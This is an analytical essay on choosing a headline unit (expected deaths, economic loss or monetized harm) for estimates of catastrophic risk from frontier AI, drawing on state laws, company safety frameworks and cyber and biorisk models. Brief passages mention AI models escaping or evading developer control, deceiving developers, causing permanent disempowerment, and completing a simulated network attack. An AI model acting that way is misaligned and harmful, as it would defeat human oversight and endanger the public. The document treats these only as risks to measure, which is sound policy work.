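# Expected Deaths or Dollars: Choosing the Unit for AI Catastrophe Estimates

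## What a headline unit is and why the choice matters

A catastrophic risk estimate for an artificial intelligence (AI) model puts numbers on how likely the model is to contribute to a disaster and how bad that disaster would be. Most of the interest is in frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Their models might help a criminal group break into a hospital network or help a terrorist make a virus, and some researchers fear that a later model could escape human control. An analyst who works through these possibilities ends up with a long table, but the people who commissioned the work usually want one figure. The headline unit is the unit of that figure, such as expected deaths per year or dollars per year.

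People disagree about the unit when one estimate has to cover several kinds of harm, not just theft. A ransomware wave mostly causes financial losses, a pandemic mostly causes deaths, and a permanent loss of human control might cause neither.

### What goes into an estimate

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) uses Kaplan and Garrick's 1981 definition of risk, which describes risk in terms of a scenario of what can happen, its likelihood, and its consequences.

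The scenario has to be a chain of events, because "someone causes an epidemic with the model's help" is too vague for an expert to estimate. An expert can estimate the probability that a biology graduate could build a known virus with the model's help, that neither the police nor a DNA supplier would stop the attempt, and that the virus would spread once released. The expert estimates each step assuming the earlier ones succeeded, so the probability of the whole chain is the product of the estimates. For example, steps of 50%, 20% and 10% give a probability of 1%.

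For one route to harm, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the result as

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts per year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm from each success. With 200 attempts a year, a 1% success rate and $5 million of damage per success, the harm averages $10 million a year.

The unit enters the estimate through h. Anterola and colleagues fix it in advance for each kind of risk. They measure cyber harm in dollars and biological harm in casualties, because converting casualties into dollars would add a "contestable conversion parameter". Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, also let the kind of risk guide the choice of unit, and use US dollars for cyberattacks.

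Criminals and terrorists do harm without AI too, so a fair estimate counts only the harm the model adds. (Loss of control to an AI system is an exception, as Murray and colleagues point out, because it has no AI-free baseline.) Anterola and colleagues start from an outside estimate that cybercrime does about $500 billion of damage worldwide each year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Using parameter values they call illustrative, they calculate that a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, available to the public through an ordinary API, would add about $68 billion a year. Nearly three quarters of that total comes from phishing, email fraud and common malware, so the figure mostly measures many small crimes, and even a very large annual loss need not include a catastrophe.

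The method is weakest for the largest harms. Murray and colleagues ask experts for a best guess and a range for each parameter, then run a simulation that repeatedly draws values from those ranges. They warn that the ranges describe uncertainty about the average and miss the full spread of events, so the method probably understates risks whose rare cases are extremely large. The method also covers only scenarios that somebody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) sorts possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has imagined yet, and proposes standing teams to shrink the last group. Companies have more basic work to do before that refinement matters. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) faults one company's framework for giving minimal detail on how it determines severity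 and probability, and recommends an explicit estimate of both in every risk model.

### Expected value and the three totals

Expected value is a probability-weighted average, found by multiplying the size of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the products. Each year, a hypothetical AI model carries a 5% chance of a network failure that kills nobody and costs $2 billion, and a 1% chance of an attack that kills 300 people and does $1 billion of damage.

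Expected deaths are the probability of each outcome multiplied by the deaths it would cause, summed over all outcomes. Here that is 0.05 × 0 + 0.01 × 300, or 3 per year. This is an average, not a forecast of three deaths in any given year. In 99 years out of 100 the attack does not happen and nobody dies, and in the remaining year 300 people die.

Expected economic loss is the same sum applied to property damage, lost output and response costs. It excludes deaths. For the invented model, it is 0.05 × $2 billion + 0.01 × $1 billion, or $110 million a year.

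Monetized harm is expected economic loss plus deaths and injuries converted into money. Analysts usually convert deaths using the value of a statistical life (VSL), the total people would pay for small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. At a round $10 million per death, the three expected deaths become $30 million, and monetized harm comes to $140 million a year.

Expected values can be added even if the two dangers are connected, for example because the same group would be behind both, so these sums hold as long as the analyst counts no harm twice.

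An expected value doesn't show whether a risk comes from frequent small losses or rare large ones. Three certain deaths every year and a 1% yearly chance of 300 deaths have the same expected value, but some regulators would not treat them as equal. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), the Dutch nuclear industry sets the acceptable yearly probability of an accident with 10 × N deaths at 1 in 100,000 divided by N squared. The limit is therefore 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills 10 people (N = 1) and 1 in a billion for one that kills 1,000 (N = 100). The larger accident kills 100 times as many people but must be 10,000 times rarer, so the rule allows only a hundredth as many expected deaths from it. A headline figure in expected deaths does not reflect this aversion to large accidents.

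Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, gives the same risk in both deaths and dollars. He models epidemics that individuals or very small groups start on purpose. If AI systems coached novices through the laboratory work and the planning of an attack, he estimates, the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. He multiplies the extra 12,000 deaths by $8.75 million, a value of a statistical life (VSL) from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, to get roughly $100 billion. That sum covers only deaths. It falls short of full monetized harm because it leaves out illness, lost output and lost schooling (he deals with economic damage in an appendix), and a reader who saw only the $100 billion could easily mistake it for expected economic loss.

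Righetti's published figures are medians, whereas an expected value is strictly a mean. Multiplying his 1.05% chance by his central toll of 2.5 million gives about 26,000 deaths a year, well above his 14,000. His 90% interval for the 14,000 runs from 1,200 to 305,000, a spread so lopsided that the mean almost certainly lies above the median.

Righetti also notes that his scenario would reach $100 billion, the level at which OpenAI's safety framework places "severe harm". Its 12,000 deaths exceed that level at $8.75 million each, but at $8 million each they total only $96 billion. Given the width of his interval, this gap doesn't reflect a meaningful difference in danger, though it would matter to whoever has to apply the threshold.

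### Who wants a single number

Regulators are the obvious users of these estimates. Touzet and colleagues outline a system in which developers model the risks of their own systems, independent experts audit the risk models, and regulators compare the results with limits they set in advance. The comparison works only if the estimate and the limit share a unit. In other industries, the limit often concerns deaths. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, many regulators accept a one-in-a-million chance per year that a given individual dies.

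Auditors have a narrower interest in the choice of unit. Anterola and colleagues argue that AI companies write their danger thresholds so differently that outsiders struggle to verify or compare them. If companies used a common unit and disclosed the inputs, auditors could at least recompute the estimates.

Insurers measure losses in money, and US law already requires some of them to estimate losses from attacks that have never happened. Carpenter and colleagues quote a 2024 federal request for data that describes a car bomb laced with radioactive caesium in Atlanta, specifying the street corner and wind speed. The request covers property damage, business interruption and workers' compensation losses, and for workers' compensation insurers may assume medical expenses only. An insurer could answer in full without stating how many people would die.

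The developer's own board can compare a risk figure in dollars directly with its revenue forecast when deciding whether to approve a release. But Carpenter and colleagues expect AI firms to assess their own operational, legal and reputational exposure, and a firm's exposure can be a small part of what the public would lose.

A single figure has real advantages. Touzet and colleagues argue that numbers make it easier to rank scenarios and to weigh a risk against a technology's benefits. Murray and colleagues add that numbers allow comparison with better-studied industries such as aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. That limit needs no unit of harm because it treats every failure it covers as equally intolerable. AI harms vary too much for this approach, since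 a regulator who only counted events would score a billion-dollar fraud the same as a pandemic.

Touzet and colleagues also warn of quantitative bias, the tendency to give numbers too much weight, especially when they look precise. The choice of unit can shape an assessment before it has produced any numbers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) observes that the planning stage of risk management determines which kinds of impact an organisation emphasises and how it measures success. A team that chooses dollars at that stage will look for dollar losses. The paper itself relies on a safety standard that defines risk in terms of harm to people, rather than a broader one that defines it as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives.

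### Four invented developers

The table below gives raw inputs for four made-up developers, and all the numbers are invented. Each chance is the amount the developer's models add to the risk that would exist without them.

| Invented developer | What might happen | Chance per year | Deaths if it happens | Economic loss if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Large cyber loss | 20% | 0 | $30 billion |
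| A | Attack on people | 2% | 1,000 | None entered |
| B | Pandemic | 3 in 100,000 | 10 million | $10 trillion |
| C | Extinction | 1 in 10 million | 8 billion | None entered |
| D | Permanent disempowerment | 1 in 1 million | 0 | $0 |

The example gives Developer A's attack no economic loss only to keep the arithmetic short. Extinction, in C's row, means the death of every human being. C's last cell is empty because the value of a lost economy when nobody is left to miss it is a separate question, and entering either a zero or a very large number would assume an answer. Permanent disempowerment means humanity's lasting loss of control over its own future, whether or not anyone dies. In D's case nobody dies and output does not fall, so both harm columns are zero, although few people would call the outcome harmless.

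Which of the four developers looks most dangerous depends on the unit. Ranking them takes several steps. The first is to identify the units that laws, company frameworks and risk models already use, since a regulator will want a figure to compare with them. The next is to estimate each developer's expected deaths and convert them into money at the rates regulators use in cost-benefit analysis. Lost years of healthy life are another measure, which depends on the victims' ages. Extinction and disempowerment need separate treatment because the value of a statistical life (VSL) comes from what people pay to avoid small risks of individual deaths, and it is doubtful that such a rate applies to either. The next step is to rank the four under each unit and find the dollar value per death at which two of them change places. The last is to pick the unit that suits the decision and report the estimate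 so that a reader can convert it to another unit.

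## The units that AI laws, company frameworks and risk models use now

A regulator who receives an estimate for one of the four invented developers will want to compare it with an existing limit. Three US states have set limits in law, twelve companies have published their own frameworks, and researchers have built risk models that attach numbers to some of them. Few of these limits share a unit, and several have no unit of harm.

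### What the state laws count

California's SB 53 came first. It requires companies that make large AI models to publish frameworks explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, and CalMatters (2025) reported that it would start on January 1, 2026. The enacted text, listed in AGORA's online archive of AI policy documents as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to either the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people (the casualty test) or more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property (the property test).

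The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model did one of three things: (1) gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; (2) without meaningful human oversight, carried out a cyberattack or did something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or (3) evaded the control of its developer or user.

This definition's casualty test counts a serious injury the same as a death, so 51 badly injured survivors would meet it even if no one died. An estimate of expected deaths leaves those survivors out, so it doesn't cover all the harm that the test counts. Even specialists can miss this difference. Anterola and colleagues describe the California trigger as more than 50 deaths.

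California's property test is narrower than economic loss. The law defines property as "tangible or intangible", which plausibly covers stolen funds and trade secrets as well as burnt buildings, but the definition doesn't explicitly include lost output, medical bills or the cost of responding to an attack. If a hospital chain lost a month's income to ransomware, all of that income would count towards expected economic loss, but lawyers would have to argue over how much of it was lost property under the California definition.

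The words "single incident" also narrow what the law covers. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, an earlier version of the bill covered a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". If a gang used a model to defraud 100,000 pensioners of $20,000 each, a prosecutor could have called the $2 billion fraud one scheme under the earlier wording. Under the enacted wording, each fraud would probably count as a separate incident, far below the limit.

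The definition also gives no probability threshold, so "foreseeable and material" doesn't settle whether it covers Developer C, whose models carry a 1 in 10 million yearly chance of extinction. Developer D doesn't qualify because its scenario, permanent disempowerment, kills and injures nobody and destroys no property. It therefore meets neither test, although evading human control is one of the three kinds of conduct the definition names.

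New York and Illinois have adopted nearly the same words as California. Senate Bill S8828 amended New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). Its companion bill (New York State Assembly, 2026) has the same casualty test, property test, single-incident rule and definition of property as California's law. So does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the bill that became SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the enacted Illinois definition "virtually identical to California's and New York's". The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on January 1, 2027.

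Accident-reporting rules use different units. California gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", while New York's Assembly text and the Illinois bill give them 72 hours. The term covers any loss of control that causes even one death or bodily injury. It also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer and nobody is harmed. Property damage counts only if it exceeds the $1 billion threshold in the catastrophic-risk definition. A developer would therefore not have to report a runaway model that destroyed $900 million of property without hurting anyone or deceiving the developer, but would have to report one that broke a technician's arm.

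The California law does not require developers to estimate harm in deaths or dollars. Large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, but they can choose the terms. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology will recommend annual updates to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but the law does not include the definition of catastrophic risk in this review.

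### Why "or" does not set a price

Dividing $1 billion by 50 people gives $20 million per person. That is more than twice the $8.75 million per death that Righetti took from the Federal Emergency Management Agency, but it isn't necessarily the value that three legislatures put on a life.

The history of the California bill suggests that its ratio of dollars to casualties is not a price on a life. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes an early draft with thresholds of more than 100 casualties and $1 billion, or $10 million per person. A later Assembly analysis gives a casualty threshold of 50 and the same $1 billion. If the ratio were a price, the drafters would have doubled the value of a life within a few months without comment. More likely, they simply lowered the casualty threshold and left the dollar threshold unchanged.

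The logic of the two tests points the same way. Write N for the number of people killed or seriously injured and L for the property loss. The statutory rule is

N > 50 or L > $1 billion

whereas a rule with an exchange rate would add the two harms together, at some value v per person, and compare the sum with a single limit T:

v × N + L > T

The two rules can classify the same attack differently. Suppose an attack seriously injures 40 people and destroys $900 million of property. It meets neither statutory test, so it falls outside the definition. With v at $20 million and T at $1 billion, it scores $800 million plus $900 million, or $1.7 billion, which exceeds the limit.

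A legislator can think 50 deaths far worse than a $1 billion loss and still vote for both thresholds, because each is bad enough to justify making a company plan for it. Dividing $1 billion by 50 deaths gives $20 million per death, but this would be a price only if lawmakers regarded 50 deaths with no damage as exactly as bad as $1 billion of damage with no deaths. The casualty test also counts serious injuries, so anyone who treats the ratio as a price has to accept $20 million for a serious injury as well as for a death.

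The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, similarly defines severe harm as either the death or serious injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Economic damage is a broader category than property damage.

| Source of the threshold | People killed or seriously injured | Money | Money divided by people |
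|---|---|---|---|
| Early draft of California's SB 53 | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | $10 million |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | $20 million |
| OpenAI's "severe harm" | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars | About $22 million to $450 million |

The range in the last row comes from reading "thousands" as anything from 2,000 to 9,000 and "hundreds of billions" as anything from $200 billion to $900 billion. A rate that varies twentyfold depending on how someone reads those words is too imprecise for a cost-benefit analysis.

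Keeping the two tests separate also avoids converting deaths into dollars. Righetti compared his 12,000 extra expected deaths a year with a $100 billion limit, and whether they exceeded it depended on the value he gave to each death. The casualty test in OpenAI's definition needs no such conversion, because 12,000 deaths are already "thousands".

### What the companies measure instead

Under California's law, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own safety framework, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. In these frameworks, though, a description of harm rarely triggers extra safeguards.

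OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do. A model reaches the "High" level for cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, such as by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. An evaluator can test for this without estimating deaths or dollars.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework comes closer to using a unit of harm. Its cyber threshold covers models that help with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm can be calculated, but the threshold gives no number or unit for "severe".

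Anthropic's most demanding threshold for chemical and biological weapons refers to damage "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19". The pandemic caused enormous loss of life and economic damage, so an assessor could make the comparison in deaths or dollars. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026), Anthropic said it is hard to be confident whether a model passes even the lower of its two thresholds for these weapons, and that it would probably revise the wording. Anthropic has no threshold for cyber risk. Version 2.2 of its policy listed the category but put off setting a threshold, and version 3.0 dropped the category in February 2026.

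The gap soon affected how companies handled two models released in April 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated 32-step attack against a corporate network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI classified the model as High, added safeguards and started a restricted-access programme. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. Anterola and colleagues compare the two models to argue for a common minimum standard.

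*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the AI risk management non-profit SaferAI, scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, which is the most risk a company will accept. SaferAI wants a tolerance to state both a probability and a severity. OpenAI's definition of severe harm gives a rough severity but no probability. The assessors found that thresholds often rest on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition, numerical or otherwise. Several companies also measure their risk relative to competitors, so limits could rise across the industry without any company breaking its own rule.

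The percentages call for some caution because the criteria adapt a proposal by Siméon Campos, one of the assessors, and the scores reward the presence of a commitment more than its quality. The low scores on tolerance still matter for choosing a headline unit. Without a stated tolerance, outsiders have to infer how much risk a company accepts from its safeguards, and they can't see when it starts accepting more.

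### Dollars for cybercrime

Connecting capability tests to statutory limits requires an estimate of how much harm a given capability would do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* argued in 2024 that expected harm was the natural basis for limits on misuse, and that estimates of it should help set capability thresholds but not decide releases on their own. Several groups have since tried to make such estimates for cybercrime. In 2025 Barrett and colleagues applied the dollar-based method of Murray and colleagues, an overlapping team, to nine attack scenarios.

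All such models start from a figure for crime without AI. Anterola and colleagues use $500 billion a year, which comes from Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), who surveyed 27 earlier estimates and then checked three sources against one another. Two were victim surveys, of British businesses and American individuals, scaled up to the whole world. The third was global spending on cybersecurity, as a stand-in for the cost of defence. The FBI's complaint centre recorded $16.6 billion in reported losses for 2024, about a thirtieth as much, because most victims never file a complaint.

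The $500 billion figure covers direct losses, response costs and defence spending, but not intellectual property theft or damage to reputation. It therefore fits California's property test badly, because it includes firewall subscriptions, which are hardly property loss, and excludes stolen designs, which may well be. It also leaves out deaths, so if ransomware shuts an emergency ward and a patient dies, the total includes only the ward's costs.

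Anterola and colleagues split the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack, from mass phishing to attacks on national infrastructure. For each kind, they estimate how many extra attempts there would be if anyone could use a model like Mythos Preview, how often those attempts would succeed and how much each success would cost. For phishing, they start from 80 million attempts a year and assume 20% more. They assume 12% of those 16 million extra attempts would succeed at a cost of $10,000 each, for a total of $19.2 billion. Their table groups the four most advanced kinds into two rows.

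| Kind of attack | Extra attempts a year | Success rate | Loss per success | Added loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account theft | 16 million | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Common malware | 3 million | 12% | $20,000 | $7.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | 300,000 | 20% | $250,000 | $15 billion |
| Ransomware against smaller firms | 50,000 | 30% | $550,000 | $8.25 billion |
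| Ransomware against large firms | 5,000 | 60% | $4 million | $12 billion |
| Data theft and extortion | 2,500 | 60% | $4 million | $6 billion |
| Unknown software flaws; attacks through suppliers | 160 | 1% | $50 million or $500 million | $0.24 billion |
| Critical infrastructure; national-scale attacks | 1.4 | 0.1% to 0.2% | $3 billion or $10 billion | $0.01 billion |
| Total | | | | $67.9 billion |

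Only the attacks in the last row cost more than $1 billion each, so no others could meet the property test in a single incident. They contribute about $10 million of the $67.9 billion, or roughly one dollar in 7,000. On these inputs, the model would add about one such event every 380 years. Anterola and colleagues still compare their total with California's $1 billion, but they say they treat that figure as an order-of-magnitude reference for yearly harm and do not claim that any one incident reaches it.

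The yearly dollar total for cybercrime is also a poor way to tell a dangerous model from a less dangerous one. The 60% success rate against large firms is Mythos Preview's result on the simulated network, where it succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. With GPT-5.5's 20% instead, the total drops to $55.9 billion. A model that never completed the simulated attack would still score $49.9 billion, because the phishing, malware, email-fraud and small-firm ransomware rows don't depend on that test.

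The 60% is also doubtful. Anterola and colleagues also calculate the chance of a complete attack by multiplying the probabilities of its steps, most of them taken from Barrett and colleagues, and get 8.4%. They note the sevenfold gap but don't resolve it. Using 8.4% in both large-firm rows would bring the total to about $52.4 billion.

More serious weaknesses are that the inputs are illustrative and that Anterola and colleagues chose the baseline rows to sum to $500 billion. Those rows imply about seven successful attacks a year costing at least $3 billion each before AI adds anything, which is a good reason not to take the expensive end of the table literally. The final total scales with the starting figure, so it falls to $13.6 billion if cybercrime costs $100 billion a year and rises to $135.8 billion if it costs $1 trillion.

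The calculation ignores how AI helps defenders. If defensive AI cancelled half the added loss in the first four rows, the total would be about $43 billion, and if it cancelled all of it, about $18 billion. Two other omissions lower the estimate. Fully autonomous attackers might launch far more attempts than the model allows, and the calculation leaves out any benefit to existing criminals. If the 80 million phishing attempts that happen anyway succeeded 12% of the time instead of 10%, that row alone would gain another $16 billion.

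Access affects the estimate more than any of these corrections. By the same method, releasing the model's weights for anyone to download would double the harm to about $136 billion a year, while limiting access to vetted customers would cut it to about $0.3 billion. To stay under $1 billion, a developer would have to limit exposure to about 1.5% of what open public access allows. Anterola and colleagues did not base these access factors on measurements, and they present the 1.5% as a target for auditors to check.

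### Casualties for biology, speed for AI research

Anterola and colleagues measure biological harm in casualties. The state laws already set a casualty threshold, so readers can compare an estimate with it directly, without the disputed conversion into dollars. Anterola and colleagues also allow a dollar comparison, using the value of a statistical life.

They also claim that this makes expected harm a common measure across cyber and biological risk, which goes too far. The estimates share a formula but not a unit. An auditor can compare each one with its own half of the statute, but can't add 30 casualties to $600 million, or say which of two developers is worse when one has higher expected casualties and the other has higher expected damage in dollars.

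They produce no casualty figure. Estimating one would take the same three inputs as for cybercrime, and in their view none of these can be observed for biological attacks. Sophisticated modern attacks have a base rate of effectively zero, so experts have to reason without precedent, and no later data can correct their estimates.

The casualty test also fits poorly with the scenarios that worry companies most. California's limit is 50 people, while the three companies write their biological thresholds for mass-casualty attacks, and Anthropic's upper threshold concerns harm beyond that of COVID-19. A limit set at that scale would miss an attack that killed 500 people, which the law plainly covers.

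For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues measure the speed of progress instead of deaths or dollars. Models that do much of the work of building their successors could speed up progress until safeguards fall behind, and could make later models harder to understand and control. That would make every other danger worse without being a particular route to harm, and Anterola and colleagues judge that nobody can yet model it as one.

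The companies' existing thresholds already work this way. Anthropic's is a doubling of the rate of AI progress, which it explains as two years' normal progress in one year. OpenAI's is a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for "several months". Anterola and colleagues take "several" to mean three and compare the extra progress each would bring:

Anthropic: (2 − 1) × 12 months = 12 months of extra progress

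OpenAI: (5 − 1) × 3 months = 12 months of extra progress

The two are equal, so they propose a shared threshold of progress at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months.

They tried the test on Mythos Preview, using a composite index of benchmark scores from Anthropic's system card. Mythos Preview scored 161 points, 16 more than Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 134 days earlier, a rate of about 44 points a year. The earlier trend, from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was about 16 points a year, so progress was about 2.7 times faster than trend, well short of five times. The test measures past progress, since the gain came from work done before Mythos Preview existed, and it can't show whether automation or extra computing power caused the speed-up.

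## Estimating expected deaths

Anterola and colleagues gave no casualty figure for biological attacks because nobody can observe the inputs. Other researchers have supplied such inputs from expert judgement. Turning them into expected deaths takes five steps:

1. List the scenarios, taking care that no two cover the same event.
2. Give each scenario a probability and a death toll.
3. Fix the period and the population that the estimate covers.
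4. Decide whether to count indirect deaths and injuries.
5. Multiply each probability by its toll and add the products.

Developer A has two scenarios, a large cyber loss with no deaths and an attack that kills 1,000 people. Developer B has one, a pandemic that kills 10 million.

A: 0.20 × 0 + 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 expected deaths a year

B: 0.00003 × 10,000,000 = 300 expected deaths a year

B looks 15 times as dangerous as A, but only the last step is pure arithmetic, and choices made in the earlier steps can reverse the ranking.

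### Probabilities

Estimating the probability of an unprecedented event relies on judgement. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the risk of human-caused epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

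Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, and the biosecurity group SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025. On that evidence, 1.5% was the better estimate of current risk.

A later experiment pointed the other way. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Of those who could use language models, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The difference was not statistically significant. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecaster had predicted 27% with language models and 12% with only the internet. After seeing the results, forecasters lowered their median estimate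 of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. The novices used models from summer 2025, so the trial is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

The forecasters also disagreed widely. Before the results came out, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more. This 200-fold gap carries over to expected deaths. Experts can catch bad inputs in better-documented fields. When Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they showed a cybersecurity reviewer, he objected to all three. He could draw on a long record of real intrusions, but no such record exists for engineered epidemics.

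### Death tolls

Williams and colleagues asked about epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths, so multiplying their probabilities by 100,000 gives a lower bound on expected deaths. The last column below uses Righetti's central toll of 2.5 million instead.

| Median expert forecast | Chance per year | Expected deaths at 100,000 each | Expected deaths at 2.5 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 300 | 7,500 |
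| AI matches top virologists | 1.5% | 1,500 | 37,500 |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 1,250 | 31,250 |
| The same, with AI safeguards and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% | 400 | 10,000 |

The choice of death toll changes every total by a factor of 25. Righetti's figure applies to epidemics that kill at least 10,000 people, so it may be too low for a group with a minimum of 100,000 deaths.

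Small changes in wording matter too. The later survey by Parry and colleagues asked about outbreaks with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. An outbreak that killed 5,000 people and shut down world trade could qualify, so the survey's forecast does not even give a lower bound on deaths.

The same problem arises with forecasts about AI as a whole. In 2022, more than 200 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a four-month forecasting exercise. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, gave a 2.13% chance that by 2100 AI would cause a catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?*, multiplies this probability by a tenth of the projected population and gets 22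 million expected deaths. The tournament's AI specialists gave a 12% chance, which would raise the estimate to about 124 million.

The post describes the 22 million as a lower bound and its calculations as unchecked. The superforecasters also gave AI-caused extinction a 0.38% chance, which the post counts separately as 39.3 million expected deaths. Almost any extinction would also be a catastrophe, so the total for catastrophes should not be smaller than the total for extinction. Leaving aside whether extinction belongs in a death count at all, assuming that everyone dies in the 0.38% of cases and 10% of people die in the other 1.75% gives about 57 million expected deaths. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses biological forecasts at three levels (1%, 10% and 100% of humanity killed) to infer a distribution of death tolls. This avoids counting every catastrophe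 at its minimum toll, but the analyst has to assume the distribution's shape between the three levels.

Averages also depend heavily on the rarest outcomes. Suppose Developer B's analysts replace the single death toll of 10 million with three possible tolls that have the same average.

| If the pandemic happens | Share of cases | Deaths | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 90% | 1 million | 27 |
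| Severe | 9% | 10 million | 27 |
| Extreme | 1% | 820 million | 246 |
| Total | | | 300 |

The extreme pandemic has a yearly chance of 3 in 10 million and accounts for 82% of the expected deaths. An analyst who dropped it as far-fetched would report 54 expected deaths a year instead of 300.

Past epidemics look similar. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, collected 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median toll was 76,000 and the average 4.9 million. They fitted a power law, in which the chance of a toll of at least x falls in proportion to

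x^(−α)

where a smaller α means a heavier tail. Their fit implies an α of about 0.62, so an epidemic at least ten times as large is only about four times as rare. Each tenfold step up in size then adds more expected deaths than the step before. The average would be infinite if the tail went on for ever, but no epidemic can kill more people than are alive. After adjusting for that limit, they raised their average from 4.9 million to 7 million.

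Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalysed the same data and found that distributions with thinner tails could fit them equally well. Seventy-two epidemics are too few to settle which distribution is right, but the average number of deaths depends heavily on the choice. Righetti compared several estimates of epidemic size and found that most implied an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths. Without epidemics that killed more than 100 million people, the range dropped to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

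Estimates from simulation face the same difficulty. In *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential* (2023), Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues simulated 100,000 versions of the coming year and estimated that respiratory pandemics kill an average of 2.5 million people a year. *When models and reality clash* (2024), a critique by REPPARE, a University of Leeds project, argues that what appears to be the same model makes extreme pandemics unrealistically likely and so greatly overstates the average.

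*On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020) concludes that forecasting a single number for something like pandemic deaths makes no sense. That seems too strong for a regulator who has to compare two developers. But the paper's argument is a good reason to distrust averages of past events, and to publish the assumed tail next to the total so that readers can see how much the total depends on it.

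### Period and population

Expected deaths add up across years as long as the yearly risk stays constant, so B's 300 a year becomes 3,000 a decade. Probabilities don't add up this way. The Center for Global Development, which published the estimates by Madhav and colleagues, gives a 4.2% yearly chance of a respiratory pandemic with about 10 million deaths. Over 25 years, simple multiplication would give an impossible 105%. The right calculation is

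1 − (1 − 0.042)^25 = 66%

Assuming that risk is constant from year to year is a poor choice for AI. The forum post's lower bounds for AI catastrophes work out at about 11,000 expected deaths a year up to 2030 and about 250,000 a year up to 2050. Dividing a forecast for 2050 evenly over the years would therefore greatly overstate the risk from this year's models.

The population counted can matter even more. The post puts expected deaths from all catastrophes by 2100 at 93.7 million worldwide and 3.6 million in the United States, or about one in 26 of the worldwide deaths. If B's pandemic killed people in proportion to population, a US agency that counted only Americans would score B at about 12 deaths a year. If A's 1,000 victims all lived in the United States, A would still score 20 deaths a year and look more dangerous than B.

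### Indirect deaths and injuries

A pandemic also kills people who never catch the disease, for example when hospitals are too full to treat heart attacks. Madhav and colleagues cite World Health Organization figures for 2020 and 2021, when countries reported 5.42 million COVID-19 deaths but total deaths were 14.8 million higher than expected without the pandemic. Their own model counts only deaths from the disease itself, reported or not, and estimates 11 to 12 million for those two years.

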